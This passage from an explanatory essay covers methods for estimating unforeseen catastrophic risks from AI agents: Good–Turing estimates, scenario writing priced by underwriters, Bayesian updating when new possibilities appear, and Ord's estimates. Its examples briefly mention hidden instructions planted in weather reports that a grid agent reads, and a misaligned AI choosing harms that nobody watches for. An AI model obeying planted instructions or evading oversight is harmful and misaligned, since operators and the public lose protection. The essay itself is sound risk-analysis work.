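The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. *NOVA* (2026), a study of how AI systems discover new things, explains that for a system that generates candidate discoveries, the estimate applies to the next candidate from the system's current version. When developers release an agent with new abilities, they change the source of incidents. Suppose that half of next year's incidents come from such an agent, and that 30% of its incidents are of new kinds. If the share of new kinds among the other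 incidents stays at 8%, the overall share is 19%.

Incident databases are not random samples either, because most records begin as news stories. Journalists prefer novel events, which would make the estimate too high. Duplicate records would make it too low, because an incident recorded twice no longer looks unique. If ten of the 40 unique incidents were recorded twice, the estimate would fall from 8% to 30 ÷ 510, or about 6%.

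Even if the 8% is accurate, it doesn't measure severity. The next new kind of incident could be a misread name at a graduation or a poisoned water supply. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, an analyst also needs the chance that an incident of a new kind kills more than 50 people. Suppose the 500 incidents occurred in one year and fell into 120 kinds. If none of the 120 first occurrences killed more than 50 people, the rule of three puts the upper bound on that chance at 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%. With 40 new-kind incidents a year, that allows about one catastrophe a year from new kinds. Observing one year without a catastrophe already gives an upper bound of three a year, so sorting the incidents into kinds gains the analyst very little.

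### Writing scenarios and pricing them

The historical record contains little about catastrophes, so *Dark Speculation* tries to reduce the number of unknown ones by imagining them. Given unlimited time, every event that Carpenter and colleagues treat as unimagined would eventually appear in the record. Speculation is meant to identify some of them sooner and with less harm.

Each round has these steps:

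1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how probable it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into a total.
5. It publishes the story and the new total, then starts another round.

The story has to include the people and machines involved, what each of them does, and how one event leads to the next. Carpenter and colleagues also want it to include a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars. The turning point is when the terrorist questions the AI system, because a monitor could flag the questions and security agencies could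 then check laboratories for the materials. Such a story can lead to a safeguard even if nobody trusts the probability assigned to it.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If a kind of disaster strikes λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The agency's total, which Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate, adds the losses from observed and imagined disasters. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still notice an imagined risk by chance, with probability π. Compared with the agency, that analyst's estimate is off by

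(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each imagined risk. The result is negative unless π is 1, so the analyst's total is too low.

The following figures are invented. The last row would not be visible to anyone in the example.

| Disasters | Rate per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined | 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Unimagined | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $500 million |

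The agency's total is $300 million a year. If π is 0.25, an analyst who doesn't speculate misses 0.75 × $200 million, or $150 million, and reports only the other $150 million. Speculation therefore doubles the estimate, but it still leaves out most of the risk, because the true figure is $800 million.

The formula measures the gap between the two estimates on the assumption that the underwriters' numbers are correct. If the imagined disaster happens only once in 200 years, its expected loss is $50 million. The analyst who ignored most of the imagined loss would then be exactly right about the observed and imagined disasters, and the agency's estimate would be $150 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility that underwriters exaggerate, and worry that one frightening story could lead a regulator to ban a harmless system. Their main safeguard is to separate the people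 who write the stories from those who price them.

### The part that never enters the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues define their total as all the risk minus the unimagined risk. This excludes the unimagined risk, the last row of the table, before any underwriting begins, so more underwriting cannot bring it into the total. They regard it as irrelevant to their comparison because neither analyst can detect it, and they later call it "exogenous", meaning that the model takes it as given and does not explain it.

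That is fair when the question is whether speculation beats doing nothing, but it is not enough for a regulator who needs to know whether the total is below a limit. Unimagined disasters also matter when the agency decides whether to pay for another round. In the model, another round is worth its cost if its expected benefit is large enough, which depends on what the next unimagined disaster is likely to be. Carpenter and colleagues assume that expectations about this are stable but admit that the assumption may easily fail.

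They also warn about overconfidence. After months of imagining disasters, an analyst may underestimate what remains. Someone who has never tried might instead assume that the unknown harms are very large. In the example, that person could add $600 million for them and come closer to the truth than the agency.

Some blind spots would remain after any number of rounds, because writers tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones. A misaligned AI system might even prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy would make them harder to share with people who could use them.

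An agency could partly test whether its scenario writers are running out of ideas. If ten teams working separately wrote 100 scenarios in total, and 60 kinds appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would give a 60% chance that the next scenario would be of a new kind. The agency should then keep collecting scenarios. A low estimate would show only that these teams were running out of ideas, and there could still be harms they had not imagined.

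### Does probability require a complete list?

Carpenter and colleagues have a more fundamental reason for leaving out unimagined harms. They argue, as discussed earlier, that probabilities can be assigned only to events that people can describe and that do not overlap. Dividing outcomes by severity meets both conditions, which are also less strict than they sound.

The argument starts from countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events will occur is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians accept this rule, but as Carpenter and colleagues mention, some, including Bruno de Finetti, required additivity only for finite collections. The difference hardly matters here because a severity scale has only a few classes, and the two versions agree for finite collections.

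The rule applies to events that do not overlap, but overlapping events, such as "more than 50 deaths" and "more than 1,000 deaths", can also have probabilities. The theory requires a description only for events that receive a probability.

Probability theory also doesn't require anyone to list the outcomes that make up an event. Tomorrow's lowest temperature could take infinitely many values, too many to list even in principle, yet forecasters routinely give the chance of frost.

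However, a coarse division of outcomes by deaths and dollars resolves only part of the objection. It covers harms whose causes an analyst hasn't thought of, but it can miss types of damage the analyst is unaware of. If an agent caused a harm that nobody yet recognises as a harm, it might not be counted in either deaths or dollars.

### Changing beliefs when a new possibility appears

Bayes' theorem can only update the probabilities of possibilities that were listed from the start. A scenario that nobody had imagined has no prior probability to update. Treating its prior as zero would not help, because updating under the theorem can never raise a probability of zero.

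The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When people become aware of something new, they should take probability from all the old possibilities in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same:

P_new(A) ÷ P_new(B) = P_old(A) ÷ P_old(B)

In the earlier blackout example, an analyst judged that a mistake by the grid agent was five times as likely to cause a blackout as an intruder. Suppose someone points out that an outsider could hide instructions in a weather report that the agent reads. If the analyst gives this a 40% share of the risk, the remaining 60% is split into 50% for mistakes and 10% for intruders, which keeps the ratio at five to one. The rule does not determine the 40%. In later work, Karni and Vierø also model people's beliefs about how likely they are to discover something new.

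In *New Theory About Old Evidence* (2016), the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the explicit ones and reserve some probability for it from the beginning. When a new hypothesis is proposed, it takes its initial probability from the catch-all, and the analyst then checks the new hypothesis against the evidence already collected. They call this approach open-minded Bayesianism.

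Suppose the grid agent has issued some strange orders, always a few minutes after reading a weather report. The analyst initially assigned a probability of 75% to mistakes, 15% to an intruder and 10% to something else. She now thinks of another explanation, hidden instructions in the reports, and gives it 5 percentage points from "something else", which leaves 5% for explanations she hasn't thought of.

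| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of the timing if it is true | Share after using the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 75% | 10% | 56% |
| Intruder | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| Hidden instructions | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Something else | 5% | Unknown | Not calculated |

The evidence is old, but it raises the probability of the new explanation from about 5% to a third. These probabilities hold only if one of the three named explanations is right. Nobody can calculate how likely the timing would be under a catch-all explanation, "something else", without knowing what that something is. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider two ways to handle this. One is to keep the catch-all's unknown values in the equations as symbols, and the other is to leave the catch-all out and treat every result as conditional on the named explanations.

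A reserve can also keep the total risk from rising when someone thinks of a new scenario. Suppose the new scenario has a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000. Without a reserve, the calculated risk of catastrophe rises by nearly that amount. With a reserve of 1 in 1,000, the analyst subtracts the scenario's probability from the reserve, which falls to 1 in 1,250, and the total stays the same. If the total jumps every time someone thinks of a new scenario, the reserve is probably too small. The agency in *Dark Speculation* keeps no reserve, so every successful round raises its total even though the world has not become more dangerous.

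Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities should always stay the same when a new one is added. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they describe someone who sees their partner visit a close friend after claiming to be working late, and who suspects an affair. Then someone else suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had not considered. The party would explain both the visit and the lie, so the probability of an affair should fall relative to that of an innocent friendship.

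The same thing can happen with the grid agent. Suppose the analyst estimated the rate of mistakes from ten strange orders in the logs, and four now look like the result of hidden instructions. The estimated chance of a blackout from a mistake falls from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, while the chance from an intruder stays at 1 in 300,000. A blackout is now three times as likely to come from a mistake as from an intruder, down from five times. Comparisons between listed scenarios are therefore reliable only if no unlisted scenario would explain the evidence behind them. Karni and Vierø's rule seems a sensible default when the new possibility is unrelated to that evidence, but an analyst should recheck the evidence before using the rule.

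### Giving a range instead of one number

If no evidence can determine the size of the reserve, an analyst can give a range, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. In the earlier example, the listed blackout scenarios had a combined probability of 1 in 50,000 a year. If the reserve is between zero and 1 in 1,000, the total is between 1 in 50,000 and about 1 in 980. A regulator whose limit is 1 in 10,000 can see from this range that the evidence does not show whether the risk is below the limit. A single figure would have hidden that uncertainty.

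The top of the range still needs a justification. An analyst who starts with a range from 0% to 100%, to avoid ruling anything out, learns nothing from experience, because that range includes the beliefs of someone so sure of disaster that a million safe tasks would hardly change their mind. The top of the range therefore barely moves, and the analyst has to exclude some beliefs at the start in order to learn.

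Nor is a range always cautious. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a rule for drawing marbles from a bag when nobody knows which colours it contains. After n draws, the chance that the next marble has a new colour lies between zero and

s ÷ (n + s)

where s is a setting for caution, usually 1 or 2. For 500 incidents and s = 2, the upper end is 0.4%. The Good–Turing estimate for the same database was 8%, or 20 times as high, because it uses the 40 kinds that occurred only once and Walley's rule ignores them. In this case the range is more misleading than the single number.

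A probability range also doesn't settle whether to approve an agent when the acceptable limit falls inside the range. A regulator who always acts on the upper end might never approve any agent, while acting on the lower end means going back to ignoring harms nobody has thought of. The regulator needs a rule for these cases, such as requiring a small trial first or a safeguard that works whatever the cause of the harm.

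### Ord's figure for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen risks from human activity will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. By existential catastrophe, he means one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
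| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord thus rates the risk from unforeseen harms as equal to the risk from engineered pandemics and more than 30 times the risk from nuclear war. To support taking unforeseen harms seriously, he imagines the leading scientists of 1930 listing the threats to humanity over the following century. They would have missed most of the human-made threats that now worry people, including nuclear weapons.

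Like Good–Turing, Ord's argument uses past surprises to predict future ones, and it is similarly weak at predicting how severe they will be. The scientists of 1930 would have missed several dangers, but none of those has yet destroyed humanity's potential, so history is much stronger evidence that new dangers will appear than it is for the figure of 1 in 30. Ord says that his estimates are meant to have the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, which makes the range for unforeseen risks roughly 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

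The number is still better than a blank, because readers can disagree with it, compare it with the other rows and ask whether society spends enough on defences that work whatever the cause. But it cannot be applied to AI agents, because it covers all human activity, a full century and a far higher level of harm than 50 deaths.

A company that runs agents could produce its own figure and partly check it. It would publish a dated list of the ways it expects its agents to cause harm, along with an estimate of the share of incidents that will fall outside the list. If it predicted 2% and 12 of the next 300 incidents fell outside, the actual share would be 4%, twice its estimate. Because the company fixed the list in advance, a year with no unlisted incidents would also be evidence about how complete the list is. The check would cover mostly small incidents, and the company would still have to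 judge how many of the unlisted ones could have been catastrophic.
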